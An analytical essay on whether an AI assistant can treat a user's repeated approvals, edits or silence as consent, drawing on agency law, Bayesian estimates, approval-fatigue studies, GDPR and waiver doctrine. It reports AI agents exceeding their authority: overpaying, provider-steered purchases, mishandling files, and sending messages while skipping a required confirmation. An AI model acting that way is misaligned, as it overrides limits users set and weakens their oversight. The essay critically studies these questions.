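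But the outsider's belief must come from the principal's conduct, and Diplock required someone with actual authority over the business to make the representation. So the assistant could not give itself apparent authority just by writing "I am authorized to place this order" in an email.

Courts have not settled how the doctrine applies to AI assistants, but they are unlikely to accept that the software alone is responsible. In a Canadian case discussed in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could get a discount the airline did not offer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. Air Canada used the chatbot to deal with its customers, so the case doesn't settle when a consumer is responsible for her own assistant.

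### How implied authority applies to AI agents

Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with an errand. At 3 p.m., you hand your assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. You say it is urgent and pick up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had implied authority to do so, because you stressed the urgency and set no price limit, and because FedEx is a common choice.

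Past conduct could change that answer. If you had picked the cheapest reliable carrier for every urgent document in the past year, and your agent knew this, his choice would be harder to defend. Under Section 2.02, an agent should take account of circumstances he has notice of. A habit can therefore narrow an agent's authority as well as widen it.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of how circumstances can undermine such an inference. An AI agent that buys groceries might reasonably assume that it should get everything at the best available price. After a bird flu outbreak, however, it would have to weigh paying much more for eggs against not buying a staple. The paper cites a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Even if a user had approved ordinary egg purchases for a year, that would not show that they wanted eggs at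 that price.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from an instruction that leaves out even more. A user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without specifying which platform to use, what transactions are allowed, or how to market the products. Kolt argues that such gaps are inevitable, so the agent needs some discretion. He takes from the Restatement the principle that an agent must interpret the principal's language and conduct, as well as the situation the principal has put the agent in. Sometimes the agent also has to ask for clarification, but asking too often would defeat the purpose of delegating. Kolt describes authority as a "dynamic and iterative process of interpretation and interaction", which suits a user whose habits keep changing.

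Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observes that a fiduciary is able to use his power for more purposes than he is permitted to. An assistant with access to Dana's bank account may be able to pay any bill, but the access doesn't show which bills she wants it to pay without asking. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the protocols connecting AI agents to tools and data can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under.

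### Where the analogy fails

Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl think that agency law can simply treat software as a human agent. Agency requires the agent's consent, and Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot enter into a consensual relationship. The law also makes agents pay for their mistakes. If you authorize an agent to spend up to $100 on a delivery and he spends $150, he may owe you the difference. A human agent therefore has a reason to check with you before he treats your silence as permission. An AI assistant has no money to lose, so it will be cautious only if its developers make it so. Dana may have to pay for a wrong inference, especially since Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation.

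The assistant's provider also has interests, which can conflict with the user's. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300, because the provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user is within budget and may never find out. A similar conflict could distort how an assistant interprets a habit. If the provider earned a fee on every payment, it would profit from an assistant that treated Dana's forty approvals as permission to pay without asking.

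Agency law is strict about such conflicts. DeMott writes that a relationship without a duty of loyalty is not an agency. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but section 8.06 sets two conditions. The agent must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and the consent must cover a specific act or type of act. No number of approvals from Dana could amount to consent to a commission she had never heard of.

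Another gap is that nobody is likely to review the assistant's inference. The Restatement's standard is what a reasonable agent would believe, and a judge can settle disagreements about that, but few people would sue over a $150 bill. Kolt also doubts that conventional monitoring and enforcement would work well for AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Blycha and colleagues propose tying each agent to an identified legal person and checking its actions in real time against machine-readable legal instruments. This could enforce a payment limit that Dana had set, but if software had wrongly inferred the limit from her clicks, the check might only enforce the mistake.

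Desai and Riedl reply that agency law can still guide the design of AI agents, "but only by analogy". They use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and they oppose giving software legal personality because companies could use it to escape responsibility. An assistant doesn't need legal status to consider what Dana has said and done, whether she knowingly accepted similar acts, and whether circumstances have changed since.

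This answers the objection about legal personality better than the one about review. A human agent knows that a court may later judge his reading of the principal's conduct, while an assistant that applies the same standard is judging its own inference. In most cases only Dana could correct it, and only if she can see what it has inferred.

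## What does repetition prove about what a user wants?

Dana can correct a wrong inference only after the assistant has made it, so it matters how much her conduct shows about what she wants. We can estimate this with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

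### Five approvals, read and unread

Suppose that before the assistant has seen any approvals, it puts the probability that Dana endorses the rule "pay supplier bills under $200 without asking" at 0.3. If she does endorse it, she approves each small bill with probability 0.98, rejecting only oddities such as a duplicate invoice. If she doesn't, she approves only half of them. These invented numbers are enough to show what determines the result.

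A probability of 0.3 equals odds of 3 to 7. Each approval is 0.98 ÷ 0.5 = 1.96 times as likely if Dana endorses the rule as if she doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by 1.96. One approval raises the probability to 0.46. Five approvals multiply the odds by 1.96⁵, or about 29, raising the probability to about 0.93.

That calculation assumes that Dana reads every request. Suppose she reads one in five and approves the others unread. She then approves with probability 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 = 0.996 if she endorses the rule, and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 if she doesn't. Each approval multiplies the odds that she endorses it by only 1.107, so five approvals raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.42. The assistant would need 34 approvals to learn as much as it did from five when she read every request. If Dana never reads the requests, she approves them all whether or not she endorses the rule, and the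 probability stays at 0.3 however many she approves.

| Share of requests Dana reads | Probability after 5 approvals | Probability after 40 approvals | Approvals needed to match 5 attentive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.93 | Almost 1 | 5 |
| One in five | 0.42 | 0.96 | 34 |
| One in twenty | 0.33 | 0.53 | 139 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | No number is enough |

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if Dana's approvals are independent, given whether she endorses the rule. Once we know her view of the rule, learning that she approved Monday's bill must not change our estimate of whether she approved Tuesday's. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes the same assumption when combining several signals from one person.

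This is a strong assumption. For someone who reads everything, it turns forty approvals into odds of more than 200 billion to one, and forty clicks from a business owner don't justify that much confidence. The assumption can also be wrong in a way that makes further clicks almost useless as evidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Dana reads every request and an 80 percent chance that she reads none. On average she still reads one in five, but five approvals now raise the probability only to 0.34, and no number of further approvals raises it above 0.35. Someone who never reads the requests would also produce a long run of approvals, so the assistant mostly learns that Dana may not be reading them.

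Refusals don't have this weakness, because Dana has to be paying attention to refuse. On the numbers above, a refusal is 25 times as likely if she rejects the rule, whether she reads every request or one in five. If 34 approvals of requests she only sometimes read had raised the probability that she accepts the rule to 0.93, a single refusal would lower it to about 0.35.

### How often people read what they approve

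The best data on attention come from Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running software. Until August 2026, it asked all users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. The company says repeated clicking leads to approval fatigue, "where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

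By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove users aren't reading the requests, since most are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user would approve those too. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them. The difference suggests inattention to the requests but doesn't measure it, because a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does.

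Anthropic also reported a more direct test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent for people who had already answered fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dana does with her bank account. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests. Even so, the decline weakens the case for counting approvals, because each one shows less as the count goes up. At a 5 percent refusal rate, Dana's forty approvals would leave the assistant at 0.53, or about even odds.

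A user who reads a request may also fail to see what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A command like "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet it runs whatever the script contains. Dana could likewise check a supplier's name and the amount without learning that the account number had changed. The attention figure in the model therefore has to be the chance that she would notice something she objects to, which can be much lower than the chance that she reads the words.

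Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent believed they read requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and said that "after that, I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Because these are self-reports, they probably overstate how careful people are.

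Attention also varied with the request. About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it means people pay least attention to small, familiar requests, which are also the ones that form patterns.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. Fatigue alone doesn't quite support a conclusion that strong, because forty approvals from someone who reads one request in five would still bring the probability to 0.96 if the approvals were independent. A better argument for the conclusion holds even if Dana reads every word.

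### Approving every payment and still wanting to be asked

The calculation so far assumes that if Dana rejects the rule, she will turn down half the bills. But she might be happy with all of these payments and still want to see each one before it goes out, perhaps because that is how she keeps track of her cash. She would then approve as often as someone who endorses the rule.

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that Dana endorses the rule, 0.3 that she is content with the payments but wants to be asked each time, and 0.4 that she would refuse half the bills. After five attentive approvals, the assistant can be about 98 percent sure that she is content with the payments. But the probability that she endorses the rule is only 0.49, and more approvals can never raise it above 0.5, because each approval is equally likely whether she endorses the rule or wants to be asked.

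Anthropic remarks that "one approval isn't a pattern" when discussing software that took a user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one. Forty approvals are a pattern but, as with course of performance, they show only that the user approves payments when the assistant asks.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence of how common such people are. In this experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Thirty-five of them began the day by setting four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

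Then they approved most of what the agent asked for. Seven of the day's actions went beyond the task the participants had been given, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The "ask" rules, which participants had just chosen so that they could decide each case, produced 199 requests for these actions. The participants approved 133 of them, or about two-thirds.

For spending money, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", so at most four chose "allow". If Dana were like them, and both groups approved payments equally often, her approvals could not raise the probability that she wants a general spending rule above 4 in 35, or about 0.11, however many she gave. The figure for her actual rule is probably higher, because "spend money" covers far more than small bills from suppliers, and Yan points out that people may have chosen "ask" because the categories were so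 coarse. The money was also imaginary. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues of practitioners who use such agents at work, 22.4 percent refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time. The two studies used different questions and different participants, so neither gives a prior for Dana, but both make it hard to justify setting the probability that she wants to be asked each time at zero.

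Other behavior can distinguish the two hypotheses. Some coding assistants let users approve an action once or approve it for the rest of the session or longer. Suppose Dana's assistant offered "always allow" next to "approve once", and that someone who endorsed the rule would pick "always allow" one time in five. If Dana reads both buttons and picks "approve once" five times running, the probability that she endorses the rule falls from one in two to about one in four. If "approve once" were the only way to approve, the same five approvals wouldn't show whether she endorses the rule.

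### What edits, requests, clicks and silence reveal

As the two buttons illustrate, we learn more from an act when we know what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues build this into a formula for robots that learn what people want. They treat everything a person does, including pushing the robot aside or switching it off, as a choice from a set of options. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to exp(β × v), where v is the value to her of what the option leads to and β measures how reliably her choices follow that value. When β is zero, she chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. When β is very large, she nearly always picks the best option available.

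The formula needs a separate term for inattention. A low β describes a user who chooses almost at random, and such a user would refuse about half of all permission requests. Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent, and people who aren't reading click "approve".

Of the four kinds of conduct, Dana's edits are the strongest evidence of what she wants. When she cuts a draft, she chooses one text out of an enormous number she could have produced, so the result shows what she wants as well as what she dislikes. In an example by Jeon and colleagues, showing a robot a complete path past a rug rules out more hypotheses than choosing between two paths the robot proposes. Dana also can't edit a draft through inattention. Suppose she would cut a draft with probability 0.9 if she prefers short emails, and 0.3 if she doesn't. Three cuts then multiply the odds that she prefers short emails by 27, almost as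 much as five attentive approvals or 34 half-read ones.

An edit doesn't establish how widely it should apply. When someone pushes a robot's arm at one moment, the robot needs an assumption about how the push should change the rest of its movement, and Jeon and colleagues supply a formula that spreads the change smoothly. The assistant needs a similar assumption to decide whether a cut to a client email also applies to emails to Dana's accountant.

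If Dana types "make this one shorter" every week, she has noticed the length of the emails and taken the trouble to object. But she hasn't said how short they should be. What she leaves out is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by standing still, but a speaker who wanted that would have said so. Similarly, Dana was already typing a sentence and could easily have added "from now on". That she hasn't done so after many weeks is only slight evidence that she prefers to decide each time, because people often don't think of giving a general instruction while they are busy with a particular email.

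Approvals rank lower because Dana picks one of two buttons in answer to a question the assistant chose, and the easier button is also the one that lets her get on with her work. Silence ranks last. Nothing prompted her to look at the messages the assistant sent without asking, so she may have been less likely to notice any one of them than a payment request. The formula counts doing nothing as a choice when the person could have switched the robot off, but this assumes she was watching. If Dana never saw a message, she had no choice to make about it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot that misjudges the options may draw worse conclusions.

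This order can change in particular cases. If Dana opened an unconfirmed message, read the client's reply and wrote back to continue the conversation, her failure to complain would be stronger evidence than a click made in half a second. Traces of effort are also evidence, so shoes lined up neatly at the front door show something about what the household wants, even though nobody arranged them to inform a robot.

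Designers disagree about how much of this to use. Microsoft's AI design guideline *Learn from user behavior* recommends personalizing a system by learning from people's actions over time. Its example is a writing assistant that adapts to the user's style, rather than one that keeps recommending content the user has "repeatedly dismissed or ignored". The guideline groups dismissing a suggestion, which is close to a correction, with ignoring one, which is silence. This does little harm for writing suggestions, where a wrong guess wastes only a moment of the user's time.

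*What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes a much stricter design. Its memory editor records whether an event was a one-off choice or an explicit preference. The assistant may recall either when asked, but it may treat only an explicit preference as lasting, and only for the task it came from. The editor never lets the assistant infer a personality trait from what someone chose. Under this rule, neither Dana's approvals nor her cuts would ever become a preference. That seems too strict for the cuts, which are good evidence. But the rule doesn't require the assistant to estimate how carefully she reads, which it is poorly placed to do.

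### When a habit is not what the person wants

An assistant could predict Dana's next click perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants. Economists know this problem well. *Debiasing or regularisation?* describes an older consensus in welfare economics that people's preferences are consistent, don't depend on irrelevant features of the situation, and can be inferred from their choices. Behavioral research then found that people systematically violate these assumptions. Their choices change with details that can't plausibly affect their welfare, so a choice made in one setting may be a poor guide to what is good for them.

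*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a guest who eats a host's chips. The guest may love them and want more, but people also choose things they don't want, and in that case a host who brings out another bowl makes matters worse. The paper treats the preferences of the guest's long-run self as the real ones, and the impulse to keep eating as an obstacle to them. Dana may be in this position with a marketing agency that she has meant to drop since spring. She approves its $150 invoice each month because she has no time to deal with it. If an assistant turned this habit into a rule, she would lose her only monthly reminder to drop the agency.

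Habits formed for convenience can look like deliberate decisions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. Writing a rule is a far clearer sign of intent than clicking a button, but Anthropic says that many users wrote these broad rules for convenience. Some probably wanted to stop the interruptions and never considered whether every command the rule covered was safe.

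The assistant's own default also shapes the conduct it learns from. If Dana cuts a 300-word draft to 180 words, her final length depends partly on the draft's length, and she might have sent an 80-word draft unchanged. If the assistant then switches to 100 words and she stops editing, contract law could count that as acceptance of the new practice. But it is weaker evidence of what she wants, since she might also have accepted 60 or 150 words. The assistant would learn more by varying the length of its drafts. If she trims the long ones and adds to the short ones until they are all near 100 words, that length reflects her own preference rather than the assistant's default.

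This doesn't mean the assistant should try to infer the true preferences behind Dana's habits. *Be Happy*, a review of ethical issues in behavioral policy, reports an objection to governments that try this. If biases are as widespread as behavioral economists say, then choices are a questionable basis for judging welfare, but a government that wants to correct for the biases has to know what people would choose without them. An assistant that stopped paying the marketing agency because it thought the "real" Dana wanted to leave would face the same difficulty, with less evidence. Unlike a government, which can't ask each citizen whenever a choice comes up, the assistant can ask Dana, although that means interrupting her once more.

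### Why European data-protection law refuses to count silence

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) avoids the problem of interpreting silence by requiring a person to consent to the use of her personal data through a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Recital 32 explains: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent."

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this approach in *Planet49* (2019). An online gaming company had run a lottery that people entered by giving their names and addresses on a web page. The page also had a pre-ticked box for agreeing to cookies that would track their browsing for advertisers. A German consumer federation sued, but the appeal court sided with the company on the cookie box, reasoning that users would realize they could untick it. The CJEU held that a pre-ticked box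 does not give valid consent.

The CJEU reasoned in part that it would appear impossible in practice to establish objectively whether someone who left the tick in place had consented. She might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box. This is the case in the bottom row of the table. When people who agree and people who never looked behave identically, repeating the behavior adds no evidence of consent.

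Contract law has accepted silence as agreement in similar-looking cases, such as the unread notes in *Kendall* and the German bonuses, but the two bodies of law protect different people. The seller in *Kendall* had relied on the buyer's apparent agreement, so letting the buyer deny it after something went wrong would have been unfair. The German employees were receiving a benefit, so treating their silence as acceptance did them no harm. In *Planet49*, the company that wanted to rely on silence had designed the box, ticked it in advance, and stood to gain if nobody noticed.

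Dana's assistant has no reliance to protect, so the main reason for contract law's generosity doesn't apply. The concern about who designs the box applies at least to the assistant's provider, which decides what the buttons say and which one is easier to press. But the regulation covers only personal data, and consent is only one of several legal grounds for using that data, so the regulation doesn't settle whether Dana's silence can change how the assistant handles her messages.

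The most useful part of the CJEU's ruling as an analogy may be its requirement that consent be specific, which applies even when someone has made an active choice. The court held that consent cannot be inferred from wishes a person has expressed for other purposes. The lottery entrants pressed a button to take part, but they were choosing to enter a lottery, not to accept cookies. By the same standard, Dana actively clicks "approve", but none of those clicks is consent to a payment she never sees.

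## When does repeated tolerance waive a safeguard?

The messages the assistant sent without Dana's approval raise a different problem from her edits and approvals, because they bypassed a protection she already had. That protection is a confirmation step, which requires the assistant to get her approval before writing to the client. A lawyer would ask whether she waived it by letting several messages go out unapproved.

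### Waiver, modification and estoppel

Under section 1-303(f) of New York's Uniform Commercial Code, a course of performance can show that the parties waived or modified a term that their conduct contradicts. A waiver is much easier to undo than a modification.

Suppose again that the mill's contract says "Monday before 6 a.m." but the bakery's owner has been accepting afternoon deliveries. If they modified the contract, afternoon delivery is now the agreed term, and she needs the mill's consent to get dawn delivery back. If she only waived the term, it is still in the contract, but she has excused the mill from it for now. She cannot claim damages for the late deliveries she excused, but she can ask for dawn delivery in future.

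Section 2-209(5), in the New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver*, sets the conditions for retracting a waiver. The owner can require strict performance again, but only for future deliveries and only if she gives the mill reasonable notice. She can't retract the waiver if doing so would be unjust because of a "material change of position in reliance on the waiver". If the mill sold its night van because she seemed content with afternoon deliveries, a court might hold her to that schedule.

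Estoppel can produce the same result. A court may stop someone from enforcing a right if her words or conduct led another person to rely on her not enforcing it. Waiver requires the owner to have given up her right, but estoppel can apply if the mill acted on a reasonable belief that she had.

A person can only waive a right she knows about. The Seventh Circuit (1979), a federal appeals court in Chicago, described an unusually clear example of knowing tolerance. A food company broke its contract with a man named Saverslak in 1963 by dropping a trademark from its turkey roll labels. He visited the plant every year and each time received a sample roll with the current label, but he did not try to enforce the trademark clause until 1970, after years of collecting royalties. It is much less certain that Dana knew about the unconfirmed messages.

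### Does a waiver require reliance?

Judges disagree about whether tolerance can be a waiver when the other side has not relied on it. In *Wisconsin Knife Works v. National Metal Crafters*, Posner (1986) held for the same Chicago court that tolerance without reliance is not a waiver if the contract requires changes to be in writing. His colleague Frank Easterbrook dissented.

Wisconsin Knife Works ordered more than 281,000 metal blanks for making drill bits, with delivery due in October and November 1981. Under its order forms, no modification would bind it unless its representative signed a written version. The seller, National Metal Crafters, missed the dates. The buyer kept accepting blanks and placed new orders in July 1982, which it later rescinded. In January 1983, after receiving 144,000 blanks, it ended the contract and sued over the delays. The seller argued that the buyer had accepted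 the delays and was pulling out only because it could not make drill bits cheaply enough for its parent company, Black & Decker. A jury found that the parties had modified the contract.

Posner held that the jury should not have considered a modification, because the writing requirement was valid and the buyer had not signed a change to the dates. But under section 2-209(4), an attempted modification that lacks the required writing "can operate as a waiver". If every informal change counted as a waiver, Posner reasoned, a company would gain almost nothing by requiring signatures. He concluded that an attempt is a waiver only if the other side relied on it. Someone who spent money because of an assurance is more believable than someone who only testifies that he received one. The court sent the case back, although Posner thought the seller had strong evidence of reliance.

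Easterbrook used the ordinary legal definition of waiver, "intentional relinquishment of a known right", and said he knew of no branch of law that also required reliance. He pointed out that section 2-209(5) lets a party retract a waiver unless the other side has relied on it, which implies that a waiver can exist without reliance. Posner answered that subsection (5) also covers waivers outside subsection (4), such as one in a signed letter. Easterbrook replied that a signed letter would be a valid modification and wouldn't need to count as a waiver. He added that "waiver" appears in the two subsections only six words apart, so it should mean the same in both.

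Easterbrook's reading fits the statute better. Posner was right to worry about people inventing concessions, but Easterbrook suggested that judges could address this without redefining waiver. They could be suspicious of alleged conversations and look for conduct that is harder to fabricate, such as accepting late deliveries without protest. On his view, the buyer had excused the delays up to January 1983 and could not collect damages for them, but it could then retract the waiver and end the contract.

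Conduct is easy to misread, even though it is hard to fabricate. Wisconsin Knife Works claimed that it had never given up its delivery dates and had tolerated the delays only as second best. Easterbrook agreed that a buyer keeps its rights if it waits for a late supplier because a replacement would be starting from further behind, but he thought the jury had rejected the company's story. Dana could say something similar if she let a message go because complaining couldn't undo it.

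### Resuming a right in English law

English courts deal with many of these cases through promissory estoppel, which can prevent someone from going back on a promise not to enforce a right. In *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), a landlord had agreed to halve the rent on a block of London flats because the tenant company could not fill them during the war. By early 1945 the flats were full. The judge held that the landlord could charge the full rent for the second half of that year. He also said that the landlord could not have claimed the unpaid half for the years when the flats were partly empty.

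In *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955), the House of Lords held that a patent owner could end such a concession by giving reasonable notice. During the war, the owner had stopped collecting a payment that its licensee owed for using more than an agreed quantity of material. The Lords counted a claim the owner had made in an earlier lawsuit as notice. A notice period gives a business time to adjust its prices and budgets. An assistant doesn't need to give one, because it can start asking again with the next message.

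### Clauses that keep tolerance from changing a contract

Parties who want to be lenient without losing their rights often add a protective clause to their contract. Under an anti-waiver clause, a party who fails to enforce a term once keeps the right to enforce it later. A no-oral-modification clause, like the one on the drill bit orders, requires changes to be in writing and usually signed.

Common-law courts traditionally refused to enforce no-oral-modification clauses, reasoning that people who can agree to a clause can also agree orally to drop it. A Pennsylvania court wrote in 1957 that the "acetylene torch" of a later spoken agreement could cut through even the most ironclad written contract. Posner called this "a conclusion disguised as a metaphor". The Uniform Commercial Code now makes such clauses effective, but according to the official comment that Easterbrook quotes, the drafters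 did not want them to limit in other respects "the legal effect of the parties' actual later conduct".

American courts disagree about whether an oral waiver can defeat a no-oral-modification clause. Posner cites a federal decision under Texas law in which the court was very reluctant to allow it. Courts in Tennessee and Florida were more willing, and in most of the decisions that allowed it, the party claiming the waiver had clearly relied on it. Some drafters also prohibit oral waivers, and Snyder (1999), in *The Law of Contract and the Concept of Change*, reports that these clauses have "starkly divided the courts". Ben-Shahar (1999), in *Rights Eroding by Past Breach*, points out that a party's conduct can waive even the clause meant to prevent waivers.

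The UK Supreme Court made English law stricter in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented office space from MWB under an agreement that required both sides to sign any variation. When Rock fell behind on its payments, its director proposed a new schedule to MWB's credit controller. The trial judge found that the controller had accepted it orally. MWB later locked Rock out and sued for the arrears, and the Supreme Court held that the oral variation was invalid.

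Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, rejected the argument that people who vary a contract orally must also mean to abandon the writing requirement. He thought it more likely that they had overlooked it, and if they had it in mind, they were "courting invalidity with their eyes open". He also noted that writing requirements help a company control which of its employees can agree to changes. Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds. He thought the parties could drop the requirement orally, but only if they said so or if it followed by necessary implication from what they agreed. The new payment schedule did not mention the requirement, and Rock and MWB could change the schedule while keeping the requirement in place.

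The law firm Macfarlanes warns in *The Supreme Court's decision in Rock Advertising is a mixed blessing* that people may act on an oral variation for months or years before discovering that it is invalid. Sumption's safeguard was estoppel, but he kept it narrow. To rely on it, Rock would have needed words or conduct that unequivocally represented the variation as valid despite its informality, and something more than the informal promise itself. In a passage Chew quotes, Sumption explained that a broader estoppel would "destroy the whole advantage of certainty" the parties had wanted from the clause.

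### Does making tolerance binding reduce it?

The law firm Benesch warns buyers that if they keep accepting late deliveries or paying higher prices without objection, a court may find that they have waived the terms they now want to enforce. Ben-Shahar used a simple model to examine Bernstein's claim that this risk makes people less accommodating.

Ben-Shahar compares the problem to enforcing a bedtime. A parent who lets a child stay up past eight once may face a harder argument the next night, and a parent who expects this will be stricter from the start. The child gets fewer late nights at first and more later on. Ben-Shahar wanted to know which effect is larger.

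In his example, a buyer has paid in advance for two deliveries worth 100 each. Suing over a short delivery costs her 30, so an opportunistic seller can deliver goods worth 70 without provoking a lawsuit. If tolerance never affects her rights, she gets 70 both times.

Now suppose that whatever she accepts the first time becomes her entitlement for the second. If she accepts a first delivery worth *v*, the seller can deliver *v* − 30 the second time, for a total of 2*v* − 30. If she sues instead, she gets 100 minus 30 in costs, then a second delivery worth 70, for a total of 140. The seller must therefore set *v* at 85 to avoid a lawsuit, and can then reduce the second delivery to 55. Ben-Shahar also considers a milder rule, under which her second entitlement is the average of the contract amount and the first delivery.

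| Effect of tolerance on the second entitlement | First delivery | Second delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Average of the contract amount and the first delivery | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Falls to the amount of the first delivery | 85 | 55 | 140 |

When tolerance is binding, the buyer tolerates less at first but later loses what she gained by doing so. Her total stays the same even when Ben-Shahar adds a third delivery or has the buyer value early deliveries more. In this model, only the cost of enforcing her rights affects that total.

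Ben-Shahar uses this result to show where to look for real differences, not to claim that it holds in practice. The most important difference he finds is the burden of monitoring. A buyer whose rights never erode may be able to check all the deliveries at the end and sue once. If her rights erode, she has to inspect each delivery promptly and object to any shortfall. He suggests this may be why so many contracts contain anti-waiver clauses. The result also fails if the buyer often misses violations, because she then loses rights without having deterred anyone.

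In the model, every short delivery is a case of the seller taking advantage of the buyer. Ben-Shahar accepts that Bernstein's objection may hold for concessions that help both sides, such as when a supplier has a genuine problem and a short delay does the buyer little harm.

On the other hand, if courts never honored tolerance, people who reasonably relied on it would suffer. Snyder describes a farmer who has agreed to sell 100,000 bushels of wheat at $2.50 each for delivery on September 1. In August the buyer agrees to wait until October. The market price then falls, and on September 3 the buyer declares the farmer in breach and buys elsewhere. If the price has fallen to $2, the farmer loses $50,000 on the sale. He might have found a way to deliver on time if the buyer had not agreed to the delay.

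Ben-Shahar acknowledges that reliance can also be useful. An inventor may be more willing to invest in a product if a patent owner cannot wait for years and then claim the revenue. As a compromise, the Code lets people retract a waiver until someone has relied on it. Charny argues in *The New Formalism in Contract* that whether stricter rules would do better is an empirical question. Strict rules can make disputes cheaper to decide, but traders who know that a court will look at the context might settle more disputes themselves.

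### Restoring Dana's confirmation step

The reliance argument for holding Dana to a waiver is very weak, because the assistant has nothing at stake comparable to the farmer's $50,000. If she restores the step, the assistant only has to ask a question before it writes to the client.

Other people may have relied on the unconfirmed messages. If the assistant agreed to a delivery date in one of them, the client may be able to hold Dana to that date under apparent authority, but this doesn't give the client a right to future messages that Dana hasn't checked. Dana may also have come to depend on the speed herself, perhaps by promising the client same-day replies. That is a reason for her to remove the confirmation step, but not for anyone to stop her from enforcing it.

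Posner and Easterbrook would both let Dana reinstate the step, but they differ on what the assistant may do before she complains. On Posner's approach, the step still applies because the assistant never relied on her silence. On Easterbrook's, she may have suspended it, and the assistant could keep writing to the client without it until she objected. Posner's approach suits an assistant better, even though his reading of the statute is less convincing. The assistant loses nothing if it treats the step as still in force, but Dana could suffer a loss if it wrongly treats the step as suspended.

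Ben-Shahar's point about monitoring supports the same conclusion, because if skipped confirmations counted toward a waiver, Dana would have to do the checking that the step was supposed to save her. An assistant could have a built-in anti-waiver rule, under which skipping a step never counts toward removing it. Dana could then overlook a skipped confirmation on a harmless message without worrying about the next one.

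Adverse possession law, which can make someone the owner of land they have occupied for long enough, offers a less strict alternative. Ben-Shahar notes that the period runs only while the occupation leaves signs the owner could observe by reasonable means. Occupation with the owner's permission doesn't count toward a claim. An assistant following this approach could count only the unconfirmed messages it had clearly pointed out to Dana, excluding any to which she replied "fine, just this once". This would deal with most of the unfairness of hidden erosion, but she would still have to answer the notices to keep a safeguard she had asked for.

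### What remains of the case for dropping the step

The better argument for dropping the confirmation step is that Dana may no longer want it. The step exists for her benefit, so she is entitled to give it up. Each confirmation interrupts her, and she may gain little from checking the answers if the client's questions are always routine. If she has read ten of the unconfirmed messages and was happy with all of them, the assistant has good evidence that it writes to this client competently. But as with the payments, her satisfaction doesn't show that she has agreed to give up the check.

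A clear statement such as "you don't need to ask me about this client" would waive the safeguard. Conduct could also waive it in a few cases, if the assistant adopted Lord Briggs's test of necessary implication. Suppose Dana is about to board a long flight without internet access and tells the assistant to answer the client's questions before she lands. It can't do that and also get her approval for each message, so she must mean it to go ahead without asking. Her instruction waives approval only for the messages the assistant has to send during the flight. Her silence about earlier unapproved messages doesn't pass this test, because she could easily have overlooked those and still wanted to approve later ones.

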